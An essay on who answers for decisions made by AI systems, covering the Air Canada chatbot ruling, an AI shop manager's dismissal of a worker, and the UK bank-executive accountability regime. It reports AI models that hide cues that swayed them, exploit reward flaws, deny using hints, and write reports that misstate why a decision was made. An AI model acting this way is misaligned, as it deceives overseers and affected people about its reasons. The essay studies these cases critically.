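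| | Accurate? | Affordable? | Wanted? | Put it online? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fares manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finance manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Service manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The airline, by majority on each point | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under its rule |

Each point passes by two votes to one, so the chatbot goes online although all three managers think it should not. If they also voted on whether to put it online, the airline would contradict its own rule. To be consistent, the airline's judgment on some question has to differ from what its members think about that question. When a customer complains, every manager can truthfully reply that she opposed putting the chatbot online, because nobody at the airline holds all of its reasons for the decision.

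Being an agent is not enough for responsibility, since animals are agents too. In Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated*, an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces significant choices, can recognise the relative value of the options, and can choose in light of those values. List's version requires a capacity for moral judgment, access to the relevant information, and control over the choice. Many companies have the capacity for moral judgment through their compliance departments and ethics committees. Pettit calls such organizations conversable, meaning that people can challenge their actions with reasons, much as they would challenge another person's.

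This account keeps the control condition but applies it to the company instead of a person, which makes it much easier to meet. No employee chose the chatbot's words about the 90 days, but Air Canada could have tested the chatbot, corrected it or taken it down.

Pettit also explains that a company can be fully responsible when its members are not, because they may have excuses it lacks. Whoever set up the chatbot may not have known the rule on bereavement fares, and whoever wrote the rule may not have known what the chatbot would tell people. The airline has neither excuse, because the rule was on its website. List and Pettit see the same pattern in the Herald of Free Enterprise disaster, where the inquiry found the ferry company itself extremely sloppy but the courts looked only for individuals to hold liable.

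None of this shows that a company must be responsible whenever its members are not. The company itself has to meet the conditions for responsibility. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, warns against inferring that a company is responsible just because responsibility gaps are undesirable. An unforeseeable stampede, like a storm, may be nobody's responsibility.

A sceptic could accept that companies meet the conditions for moral responsibility and still ask what it adds to fines and damages. It adds very little if all a company ever does is pay. It adds something only if people can get reasons from the company and persuade it to change its decisions by offering reasons of their own.

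### When software makes the company's judgments

List regards a group agent as a kind of artificial intelligence made of people and procedures instead of circuits. He concludes that if companies can be responsible, AI systems could be too, at least in principle. In both cases, he ties human responsibility to carrying out the act, as a manager or a machine's operator does, authorizing it, as directors, owners and regulators do, or designing the organization or system. Nobody at Air Canada told Moffatt about the 90 days, so that leaves only the people who authorized or designed the chatbot. List thinks their responsibility may be less than we would have assigned to a person who did the same thing.

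List also points out where the comparison between companies and AI systems is weaker. People make up a company, whereas they only cause an AI system to exist, as parents cause a child to exist. A company may be able to respond to reasons only because its members can, and an AI system has no members. He replies that different mechanisms can produce the same ability, so what matters is whether the company as a whole responds to reasons.

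If Air Canada gradually replaced its pricing staff, its complaints staff and finally its compliance department with software, it would probably still have access to the relevant information, perhaps more than before. It is less certain that it would still have control. Air Canada's website already contained two incompatible rules, and the conflict came to light only after a customer complained and an employee compared a screenshot with the policy. A company run by many separate systems would need some part that notices and resolves such conflicts. Software might do this well, but someone would have to build that function in.

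Moral judgment is the hardest of the three. In 2021 List did not claim that any AI system was truly conversable. Current language models discuss objections to a policy fluently, so the difficulty now is whether an objection has any effect. If a chatbot agrees with the customer and apologises while another system keeps applying the old refund rule, the customer is not reasoning with the company in Pettit's sense. The same is true of a call centre whose staff may only read from a script, so employing people is not enough to make a company conversable either.

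Whether it is necessary depends on List's reply. If the ability to respond to reasons can be built out of anything, a company could in principle keep it after the last employee left, provided that its systems passed complaints to something that could change the rules. If companies only ever borrow the ability from people, a company without people has lost it, and its customers will find that they are complaining to a set of procedures. List's argument does not rule out the second possibility. It shows that companies can have reasons that no member shares, which is different from showing that they could respond to reasons if no member did. (Whether an AI system could answer for its own decisions is a further question.)

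List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take over the responsibility. Where neither is realistic, he suggests strict liability for owners and operators. He wants to stop anyone from escaping responsibility on the grounds that "the algorithm did it". *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous. It adds that an agreement to transfer responsibility can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only if there is an independent reason to hold the group responsible. Strict liability would have spared Moffatt the need to prove carelessness, and Air Canada would have had even less reason to explain itself.

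### Who stands behind the words

Moffatt's case also raises the question of why a customer was entitled to believe the chatbot. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something means committing oneself to defending it with reasons. A parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red is not asserting anything, even if it is always right. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like these squawks, and that a machine cannot give testimony because nobody can hold it responsible for what it puts out.

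They argue that a machine's output is therefore worthless as evidence unless a human being vouches for the machine. They call this problem the testimony gap. People rarely notice it, because somebody has usually vouched for the machine before they come across it. Moffatt had no independent reason to think that this chatbot knew about refunds. Its reply was believable because it appeared on Air Canada's website, and Rivers found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on it. In effect, the airline vouched for the chatbot by putting it there, then tried to withdraw that assurance at the tribunal.

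"Worthless" seems too strong. Brandom allows that someone who knows the parrot is reliable can infer from its squawk that something red is nearby, just as they can infer the temperature from a thermometer. A customer who had tested the chatbot on fifty known rules could treat its next reply in the same way, but hardly any customer has done this. If that reply were wrong, such a customer would have misjudged an instrument, whereas Moffatt had a complaint against the airline. The theory explains this difference well, but it depends on Brandom's account of assertion and on the premise that machines cannot be morally responsible. List thinks future machines might be.

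Someone can vouch for software without understanding how it works. Sparrow and Flenady think it may be enough that a person whose judgment her peers respect has watched the machine over time and found it reliable. Air Canada could have had such a person compare the chatbot's replies with the fare rules, and she could have told Rivers how often it went wrong. If she had said only "the machine said so", she would have been trying to excuse herself rather than justify the chatbot's statement.

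Sparrow and Flenady also worry that companies and courts will hold people responsible for claims they never vouched for and could not have checked. Air Canada's representative might have been in this position if Moffatt had demanded that she personally defend the chatbot's reply. The tribunal avoided the problem by holding the company responsible, but this is only a partial solution if Sparrow and Flenady are right that only a human being can vouch for a claim. The company can pay damages for the chatbot's false statement, but it is much less clear that it can vouch for what the chatbot says when none of its employees does.

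Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, is more doubtful that companies can answer for their chatbots. Someone who makes an assertion or a promise owes something to the person she is speaking to, and usually to nobody else. Many philosophers treat a chatbot as a proxy, so that the company speaks through it and owes the customer whatever a speaker would owe. Löhr accepts this for simple purchases, but not for a sophisticated assistant that keeps learning in its owner's home. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's voice assistant and gets socks, Amazon owes the apology. But if a learning assistant wrongly states that the sun is shining, or forgets to turn on the oven at six, Amazon can reply that the device is still learning and is not defective. Amazon can say whether the program is working as it should, but not why the device failed. So there seems to be a commitment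 that no human or company bears. Löhr concludes that we must either extend responsibility to such chatbots or accept that they are not really speaking, and he prefers the first.

The chatbot's statement to Moffatt is closer to the order for chocolate than to the remark about the sun. It appeared on the airline's website and concerned the airline's refunds, which customers can reasonably expect the airline to know about better than anyone. The proxy view therefore gives the right result here. Löhr also seems to conflate fault with answerability in the harder cases. When Amazon explains that the device is still learning, it is giving an answer, and the owner can ask why Amazon sells devices that make such mistakes in people's kitchens. The proxy view cannot explain why a particular failure happened. Air Canada may have had no idea why its chatbot produced the 90-day rule, and its liability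 did not depend on finding out.

The tribunal's remedy also fits the idea of answerability. Rivers treated the chatbot's words as a careless statement of fact, so he did not need to decide whether the airline had promised Moffatt a refund.

### The case under the five questions

Three Air Canada employees appear in the decision. One quoted fares over the telephone, one wrote the February email and one represented the airline before the tribunal. Rivers names none of them and does not suggest that any helped choose or test the chatbot. So the company is clearly answerable in law, but it is not clear which person should be asked to answer. The employees could speak for the airline, but as far as the decision shows, they had no reasons of their own to give for what the chatbot said.

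Moffatt had standing both as the customer who received the chatbot's reply and as a party to the case, and being a party gave the standing as a customer practical effect. AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, a law firm's summary, describes the tribunal as an online body that hears certain claims worth up to $5,000. Moffatt had no lawyer, the parties argued in writing, and the airline had to refund the $125 fee. A customer without a screenshot would have been in a much weaker position, although the airline might have had a record of the conversation.

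Rivers looked for an answer about the care the airline had taken with its website, and never asked why the chatbot had generated that sentence. This was reasonable, because knowing how the chatbot worked would not have helped Moffatt understand why the airline had expected customers to distrust it.

Somebody at Air Canada presumably knew why the airline had installed a chatbot and what checks it had made, but nobody told the tribunal. A tribunal has limited means of making a company give such reasons. When the airline failed to show what a bereavement fare would have cost, Rivers assumed that its evidence would not have helped it and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 for each flight. He could count the airline's silence against it when setting damages, but a company that prefers to stay silent can afford to lose many claims of this size, and losing them may even cost less than finding out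 what its chatbot has been telling people.

Refunding Moffatt and correcting the chatbot were also handled separately. The representative who admitted the error said the airline had noted it for correction, but did not give Moffatt the refund. Rivers awarded the money, but his order did not require Air Canada to change the chatbot. Someone at the airline still had to act on the note for later bereaved customers to get the right rule.

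## The AI shop manager: whether an AI can answer for its own decision

Air Canada came close to claiming that its chatbot was responsible for its own words, which the tribunal thought remarkable. An AI agent called Luna has made much the same claim about itself. Luna manages Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles and prints. Thirteen days after the shop opened, a post titled *On Running a Real Business* appeared on its website under Luna's name. The post states that if the shop fails, "it's my failure, not a team of engineers pulling levers behind a curtain", and that Luna could technically fire staff but would not do so lightly. A few months later, a worker lost their job on Luna's recommendation.

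### How the worker lost the job

Andon Labs, the start-up that owns the shop, tests what AI agents do when they run real businesses. It signed the lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, chose the stock, set the prices and interviewed the applicants. Andon Labs published its account of the dismissal on 14 August 2026. The same day, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presented the case in Time as a glimpse of what having an AI boss could be like.

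When Andon Labs asked whether the shop had any basic rules, Luna at once wrote a full staff handbook. According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, three unexcused late arrivals within thirty days could bring a formal written warning, and further lateness after a warning could bring reduced hours or dismissal. One worker then came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and on a Sunday, working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna excused the lateness every time. When the worker wrote one morning to promise arrival at 10:45, Luna replied that this was "no problem at all" and that the first hour was always quiet, and the worker clocked in at 11:08.

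By then the handbook had dropped out of the model's working memory, the limited text it can draw on when writing a reply. So nothing led Luna to compare the late arrivals with the rule until a member of the lab's staff told it to search its stored notes for the handbook. Luna found the handbook and proposed a documented verbal warning, saying that the file contained no earlier formal step. It offered to go further "if you see cause I'm underweighting".

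The next exchange matters most to the question of who decided. The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* relays it from management logs that Time obtained. The staff member told Luna that several conversations about the lateness had already happened offline, complained that something seemed to go wrong on every shift, and added, "I want you to think about if this is really the right fit." Luna recommended dismissal only after this. Lukas Petersson, the lab's chief executive, admitted to Time that the staff member had asked a leading question.

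Reports disagree about who told the worker. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes as if Luna did. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) adds that Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, so a human had to hold it. These last two accounts are consistent with each other and with the contracts, which make Andon Labs the legal employer of everyone who works in the shop. A person at the lab probably both approved the dismissal and delivered the news.

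### Whom the worker could question

The worker could therefore ask whoever reviewed the recommendation, whoever wrote the leading question, or Petersson, who has defended the outcome in public. The worker could also ask Luna, which staff contacted by text message, but Luna was not always easy to reach. The Next Web describes two doctors who tried to buy mugs in June and found it offline. They then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with it, some of which went unanswered.

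Fortune (2026) reports that the shop's staff are employees of Andon Labs with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so a dismissed worker has standing to complain to the employer and, if necessary, to a court. It is unclear whether this worker wanted to complain. According to Profile's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, a Russian summary of Time's article, the worker did not respond to Time's request for comment, and Time agreed with the lab not to publish a name.

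The worker has a better complaint about the months before the dismissal than about the dismissal itself. The handbook counted only unexcused lateness, and Luna had excused the worker's. A worker who is repeatedly told "no problem at all" can reasonably believe that the lateness is acceptable. The handbook also required a written warning before dismissal, and the staff member had mentioned only conversations. The Next Web states that Luna had issued progressive warnings for months, which is hard to reconcile with Luna's own note that no formal step was on file. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) quotes Petersson's reply that the firing was warranted, in which he points to what he calls the shop's clearly stated policy. That policy may not have permitted the dismissal when it happened.

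The reasons for the decision were easier for this worker to reach than for the nurse whom the letting agency's software turned down. The logs record what each side wrote, and the staff member can explain why the question took the form it did. Andon Labs can also put things right by reinstating someone, paying compensation, or giving Luna a handbook that stays in view. Luna can recommend any of these steps but cannot reinstate anyone itself.

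There was no responsibility gap here, because Andon Labs reviewed the decision and employed the worker, so it owes the answer. The Next Web observes that the harder question comes "when nobody stands behind the agent". If the lab had let the recommendation take effect without review, the worker might have had only Luna to ask.

### Demanding answers from a machine

Daniel Tigard thinks people should be able to make such demands. His *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021) responds to John Danaher's worry that technology can sever people from the world around them, so that they no longer understand or take part in what happens there. One cause is machines whose behaviour nobody can make sense of. Tigard proposes building some devices, such as robotic assistants and personal AI programs, with what he calls technological answerability, the capacity to recognise a human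 demand for an answer and respond accordingly.

Luna seems to have plenty of that capacity. It recognised and replied fluently to a question about the shop's rules, one about the worker and, on its website, one from strangers about whether it could fire people. If this were all that answerability required, the worker could simply have asked Luna. But Tigard is concerned with keeping people connected to their surroundings, and a device could do that without being responsible for anything, as a good timetable display does. In another 2021 paper, *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he goes further and argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can include technological entities.

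Mark Coeckelbergh's *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2020) assumes that only humans can be responsible. Philosophers usually ask what the responsible person must know and control. Coeckelbergh adds that people are also responsible to someone, the person affected, whom he calls the patient of responsibility. That person may demand reasons for what someone did to her with the help of AI. He considers this an important justification for making AI explainable, and perhaps the main one.

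Coeckelbergh grounds the duty to give reasons in the worker, who lost a job however one classifies Luna, so doubts about Luna's nature do not remove that duty. He directs the demand for reasons at people. Tigard and Coeckelbergh can both be right, because it may be a good idea to build Luna to respond to questions even if the duty to answer stays with Andon Labs.

### When a correct cause is no answer

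Suppose engineers found that Luna recommended dismissal when the conversation included the remark about the "right fit" and a warning when it did not, and they repeated the test until nobody doubted the result. The worker would then have a correct causal explanation of the recommendation but no reason that justified it, because a colleague's hint at an outcome does not count in favour of it. Similarly, the lost handbook explains why Luna tolerated the lateness for so long but does not show that Luna was right to tolerate it.

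The worker could still use the causal explanation to identify whom to question. If the staff member's sentence changed Luna's recommendation, that person was more involved in the decision than the headlines suggested. But between Luna's first and second recommendations, the staff member both supplied new information and signalled the result the lab wanted. The new information, that conversations had already taken place and had failed, is a real reason for going beyond a warning. Either the information or the hint might have moved the model. Andon Labs replayed the scenario with seven leading models, and The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the most advanced ones reached Luna's verdict while weaker ones hesitated. This agreement does not show which of the two influenced the models, since a replay of the full exchange contains both.

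### Whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that moved it

The reason Luna gave was that the warnings had brought no improvement. Several experiments have tested how far such explanations can be trusted, most by planting a cause for a decision and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. They gave multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which both write out their reasoning before they answer. One kind of hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and another was a snippet of data that appeared to give away the correct answer. When the hint changed the model's answer to the one it pointed to, Claude's reasoning mentioned the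 hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's in 39%.

The model can tell from the professor's opinion, as from the staff member's remark, what somebody with authority would like to hear. The experiment suggests that a model may follow such a cue and then write a page of sensible argument that doesn't mention the cue.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where exploiting a flaw could earn a high score. The models learned to exploit it in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned the flaw in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Training on harder problems made the explanations more faithful at first and then stopped helping.

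Walden's *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026) extends the work of Chen and colleagues by testing whether models deny using hints, not just whether they fail to mention them. He told models that they were allowed to use hints and asked them directly to report anything unusual in the prompt. They still denied relying on hints that his comparisons showed they had used. This is closer to the worker's situation, because the worker also asks directly for a reason.

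In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still writing. On easier questions that mostly required recall, the probes could identify the answer long before any sign of it appeared in the text. Much of the remaining reasoning was therefore for show. Stopping the model as soon as the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on these questions, with similar accuracy. On hard science questions it cut the text by only up to 30%, which suggests that the model was working something out as it wrote.

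That difference gives some grounds for optimism. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in a 2025 study that models' written reasoning almost always showed them working through a hint when it was too complicated to use otherwise. Written reasons seem most trustworthy when writing them out helps the model reach its decision. Counting late arrivals and checking them against a handbook may be a task of that kind, but a model can take a hint from its employer without writing anything about it.

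These experiments mostly use examination questions, and the older ones use models that Anthropic and others have since replaced. According to Andon Labs, Luna ran on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal, which Chen and colleagues did not test. The experiments show that nobody can confirm Luna's stated reason just by reading it, though they don't show that it was false.

Luna's records contain an example of this problem that involved no planted hint. One afternoon the worker messaged to say that they were going out to a store, which would leave the shop open and empty. Luna told them to stop, then wrote in a report for the lab that the incident "reinforces the separation already greenlit". The lab had already approved the dismissal by then. Someone reading the report later could easily take the incident for one of the reasons for the dismissal, even though the decision came first.

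### People who defend choices they did not make

People, too, can give reasons for choices they did not make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of these rounds, and in no more than 26% when later suspicions were included. In the other swapped rounds, they gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wore none.

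The researchers named this choice blindness. They found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the explanations for swapped photographs and those for real choices. So a person's confident account of why she chose something is not good evidence that she has looked inward and found the cause.

People may not care much about faces, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tested moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They stopped 160 people and asked how far they agreed with a list of statements. A trick page in the questionnaire then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. When asked to discuss their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view, and 53% argued plainly for the opposite of what they had first marked.

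A language model can behave in a similar way. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), inserted an out-of-place word into a Claude model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to write it. Usually the model called the word an accident. Lindsey then inserted a representation of the same word into the model's internal activity before the point where the word appeared. This made the model more likely to accept the word as intended and explain why it had written it. The result suggests that the model was checking something internal, not just rereading its text. It also means that somebody with the right access can give the model a false record of its own intentions, as the card trick does to people.

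### Accurate reports and reasons one stands behind

Requiring people to report accurately what moved them seems too strict a test of answerability, since many would fail it on most days. On Hieronymi's account, it is too strict because a person is answerable for having settled a question, and giving a reason is partly a way of showing where she stands on it. A human manager might dismiss the late worker on a morning when she is in a bad mood, and a psychologist might show that she would have let it pass on any other day. She can still say that 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts are too many, and that she would defend the decision now that she has calmed down. The worker can dispute this, but if it is a good reason, her mood does not make it a bad one.

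The accuracy of an explanation matters more when the hidden cause is itself the wrong. An employer may say she dismissed a worker for lateness when her real motive was the worker's sex or accent. Lateness might justify some dismissals, but she did not dismiss others who were equally late, and the worker has a grievance that can't be seen from the stated reason. This worry applies to Andon Market, where the AI manager was paying female employees less, according to an April headline on the site that later published Barmann's account. An explanation of one worker's wages there could sound sensible, and someone would have to compare all the wages to discover what it left out.

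An answer does not need a perfect report of what caused the decision, but the person who gives it has to stand behind her reasons by applying them to the next case, letting them count against her, and giving them up openly if she cannot defend them. Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and colleagues found that people can come to hold a view in this sense after being tricked. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), some of those who had accepted a false record of their opinions still leaned towards it a week later, and the effect was larger in those who had argued for it.

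Luna's conduct gives little sign of such commitment. In July, a worker said they would be half an hour late, then opened the shop 91 minutes late. News Anyway reports that Luna logged this as "no issue" and answered "no stress, get here safe". The handbook required three late arrivals before even a warning, but a manager committed to the rule would at least have counted this one. A further difficulty is that Luna was running on a different model, Claude Fable 5, in this exchange. A worker who asks Luna for reasons next month may be asking a new model that has read the old one's notes. A human manager who takes over a predecessor's file is in the same position, and people would not usually say that she is answering for her own decision.

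Better engineering might fix much of this. A future Luna could always keep its handbook in view, check its decisions against one another and revise a rule when a worker shows that it is unfair. It would then do much of what standing behind a reason involves, though the rest is harder to build.

### No stake and no amends

Robert Sparrow, who later helped to identify the testimony gap, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that we can hold someone responsible only if we can punish or reward her, and that a machine which cannot suffer cannot be punished. Answerability requires less than punishment, so the argument does not apply directly, but a similar one does. When a manager tells a worker "I was wrong about you", she loses something by admitting it, and the worker can see that. Luna's post describes a person's livelihood as a serious matter that it does not treat casually, but Luna's position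 would have been the same if it had treated the matter casually.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson make a related political argument that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to being judged themselves, even if a machine would judge more accurately. A human manager knows what it is to need a job and could be dismissed herself, whereas Luna cannot be put in the worker's place.

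A more practical objection is that Luna cannot make amends. It cannot reinstate the worker, and the money in the shop's account belongs to Andon Labs. The lab could give Luna a compensation fund and the authority to reverse dismissals, but if Luna paid the worker with the lab's money, the lab would be making amends through Luna. A company has no feelings either, but it can correct its mistakes and pay its debts with money it could otherwise have used for itself.

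In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (2024), Altehenger and Menges argue that blaming AI systems like Luna can have a point. They take up List's proposal that regulation should be ready for powerful autonomous systems, and ask whether the everyday practice of blame should be ready for them too. Their view is easier to accept given that blame does more than hurt the person blamed. Whether or not Luna minds, a worker who protests that Luna treated her unfairly tells her colleagues that the rule was unjust, and may prompt the lab to change it.

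But blaming Luna in this way mostly affects the people who overhear it, and the danger is that people will blame only Luna. Andon Labs announced that an AI boss had fired a human employee. A worker who directed all her resentment at that boss would overlook the person who wrote the leading question. So blaming Luna may be useful, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for questioning the lab.

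### What goes missing when no person decides

Petersson told Business Insider that the lab would have stepped in if Luna had made an illegal or unethical decision. That is a sensible rule for a supervisor, but checking a decision this way requires less than making it. Someone who checks that a dismissal is not unethical has not judged that it is better than a warning, a change of hours or waiting another month. If the lab had only done this check, no person would have made that comparison, and the worker would have had nobody to persuade. But the staff member's question suggests that somebody at the lab had made the comparison before the lab had Luna reach the conclusion.

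This arrangement can suit an employer but be unpleasant for the staff. Felix Carson, another of the shop's workers, told Time that he found working for the AI repugnant and stayed because he needed the job, though he agreed that a human manager would have acted sooner. A colleague told Pirate Wires it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his manager "a damn near non-entity".

Even when Luna was lenient, it had not chosen to be. A human manager who knows the rule and lets a late arrival pass has chosen to be kind, and the worker can thank her, take advantage of her patience or feel ashamed of having done so. Luna sent its reassuring messages while the rule was out of its view, so the worker may have believed that someone was being patient with them when nobody had yet considered whether to be.

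## The bank executive: a person appointed in advance to answer

The worker who lost a job at Andon Market could question a person only because somebody at the lab happened to have reviewed the decision. A company can leave less to chance by choosing, before anything goes wrong, who will answer, as British banks have to do. Whether the appointment is more than a formality depends partly on whether a person can become answerable for a harm just by agreeing to be.

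### The commander's blank cheque

The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens argued in 2015 that someone can be held responsible for what weapons do when they act without human direction. Like Matthias, they thought it unjustified to hold the programmers responsible, and they saw no point in holding the machines responsible. They proposed that a person of high military or political rank should accept responsibility beforehand for whatever the weapons do, even if nothing except this agreement connects her with the harm. They called this a "blank check". Whoever accepts it can be blamed and punished, and anyone who refuses it may not take the post.

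They point to two similar existing practices. A patient who consents to an operation takes on some of its risks, and cannot complain if one of them occurs even though the surgeon worked properly. Someone who accepts a post also takes on new duties, as a new university lecturer has to teach and do research.

Kiener criticised the proposal in 2022. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills civilians although the commander took every precaution. Blame implies a fault, and the commander was not at fault, so blaming her would be a mistake whatever she signed. Announcing that you deserve hatred doesn't make it fitting for others to hate you, and Kiener thinks the same is true of blame. If the commander had been careless, she would be to blame whether or not she had signed.

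Champagne and Tonkens could reply that the law sometimes convicts people who are not at fault. Kiener answers that such offences are mostly minor and carry little stigma, whereas unlawful killing in war is a grave crime. The commander's consent also does little to justify holding her responsible, because she gives it once, when she takes the post, without knowing what the weapons will do. Letting her decide case by case would be fairer to her, but she could then decline, leaving nobody responsible.

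These objections succeed against blame and punishment, but they don't apply to compensation. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend defaults, even though she did nothing wrong, simply because she signed. A state could likewise promise to pay the families of people its weapons wrongly kill. But Champagne and Tonkens wanted more than a guarantor, who does not have to explain anything.

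### Taking responsibility after an accident

David Enoch thinks the blameless lorry driver ought to take responsibility after the accident, but in his view people can take responsibility only for what falls within what he calls the penumbra of their agency. The child's death falls within the driver's penumbra, but nobody can take responsibility for the movements of the planets.

Kiener's 2022 proposal combined parts of both views. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that some AI systems do create responsibility gaps. He argued that people involved in developing or using such a system can make themselves answerable, though not blameworthy, for the harm it causes. They can do so beforehand, as Champagne and Tonkens's commander does, or afterwards, as Enoch's driver does. Usually they have to say so explicitly, but in everyday life an apology may be enough.

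Kiener starts from the philosopher David Owens's account of promising. Owens holds that people can bind themselves by promises because we have an interest in controlling what others are obliged to do. If a friend promises to help you move house, you decide whether to hold her to it. Kiener thinks that people who have suffered harm have a similar interest in being owed an answer, because the power to demand or waive it gives them an active part in what happens next. Those who were involved also have an interest, since they may want to be able to meet that need. He adds that nobody could reasonably reject a moral principle that let people take on such an obligation.

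The argument also limits who can take responsibility. A stranger who claimed responsibility for a self-driving car's crash would not help the victim's family, and might insult them or distract them from the people they should be asking. Kiener therefore requires involvement, which he finds more definite than Enoch's penumbra. Taking responsibility is worth more the closer someone was to the harm and the more important her contribution was.

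People may prefer not to volunteer, but Kiener allows that they are sometimes obliged to, for instance when the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully do it. He also considers making responsibility a condition of certain posts. This was unfair to the commander when responsibility meant blame and punishment, but he thinks it is acceptable when it means only having to answer.

### What a declaration can add

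A natural objection is that responsibility depends on what someone did, so nothing she says afterwards can change it. For example, a man who confesses to a burglary he had no part in does not become a burglar. Kiener replies that answerability consists of obligations to explain, apologise and take precautions in future, and that people create obligations by declaration whenever they promise something.

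This is enough only if an obligation to answer amounts to responsibility. A railway's press officer might promise a bereaved family that she will answer all their questions about a crash. She then owes them answers, but nobody would think she had become responsible for the crash. Kiener can say that she had no part in running the trains, but the same doubt arises about a signalling engineer who did. Kiener himself holds that a fitting apology requires the person to be responsible. If the engineer had nothing to apologise for before she made a declaration, it is odd that making one could change that.

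Strict answerability, his later view, avoids this difficulty. The engineer is already answerable, along with perhaps hundreds of others, and by coming forward she only permits the family to single her out. This much more modest claim is convincing because consent often removes a complaint of unfairness, as when someone who volunteers to go first cannot object that others should have gone before her.

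It also gives up most of the earlier idea. If there is a responsibility gap, nobody is answerable, so the family has no one to single out. Kiener left room for this change in 2022 by allowing that people who deny that gaps exist could see the declaration as moving responsibility from a vague group to one main holder.

Being allowed to question an engineer does not ensure that she knows anything, or that anyone in the company listens to her. Someone who must answer on behalf of hundreds of people needs a job that gives her information and authority before an accident happens.

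### An appointment with duties attached

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which came into force on 7 March 2016, makes it part of a senior bank executive's job to answer for an area of the business. The Prudential Regulation Authority enforces it for the safety and soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for their conduct. Senior executives hold defined functions, and a written statement sets out what each is responsible for. Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with the regulators' rules.

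The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) explains why the regulator fined Carlos Abarca over a failed computer migration at TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers. No AI was involved, but Abarca had to answer for a complicated system that other people had built and that he could not have inspected himself.

TSB had split from Lloyds in 2014 and still ran on Lloyds's computers. After the Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid, TSB decided in December 2015 to move to a British version of Sabadell's platform. It hired SABIS, Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, to design, build and run the new system. Abarca had been chief executive of the Spanish part of SABIS until he joined TSB as chief information officer in October 2015. He became responsible for designing and managing the migration and for TSB's relationship with SABIS. The bank's risk register listed him against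 the risk that the migration would cause instability and bad outcomes for customers.

TSB planned to migrate in November 2017 but fell behind and postponed. It moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and so did the technology in branches. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and the bank needed at least eight months to resolve it.

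### What the regulator asked him about

SABIS relied on 85 other companies, and TSB had no contracts of its own with them. Eleven of them did work that the rules counted as critical or important, and SABIS regarded four as critical. In October 2017, a report to the board warned that TSB still could not understand all the risks in the services that SABIS would provide. Services that had already moved to the new platform, including the mobile app and cash machines, were also having problems.

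Two weeks before the migration, SABIS wrote to Abarca to confirm that the platform would be ready, but mentioned tests that were still to come. It also reported assurances from three of the four critical subcontractors, which it had requested only the day before. The fourth assurance arrived on 10 April. All but one of the four contained caveats about unfinished tasks or tests.

On 17 April Abarca signed an attestation for the board. Its only paragraph on SABIS ended: "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." Neither the 972-page memorandum recommending the migration nor any other board paper included the letter.

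The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Abarca had relied too heavily on the letter, which was partly a statement of what SABIS expected to happen. He should have questioned it further and found out whether SABIS had critically assessed what its subcontractors told it. He did not ask for an updated confirmation before the board decided. He also did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the earlier services ran into trouble, or consider what those problems meant for everything still to come. Besides having contracts that met the outsourcing rules, the bank had to check how SABIS carried them out.

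The technical problems came mainly from configuration, capacity and coding. The regulator wanted to know how Abarca had satisfied himself that the people doing this work were ready. It did not claim that he had configured anything badly or should have read the code. The nurse could ask the letting agency's director the same kind of question.

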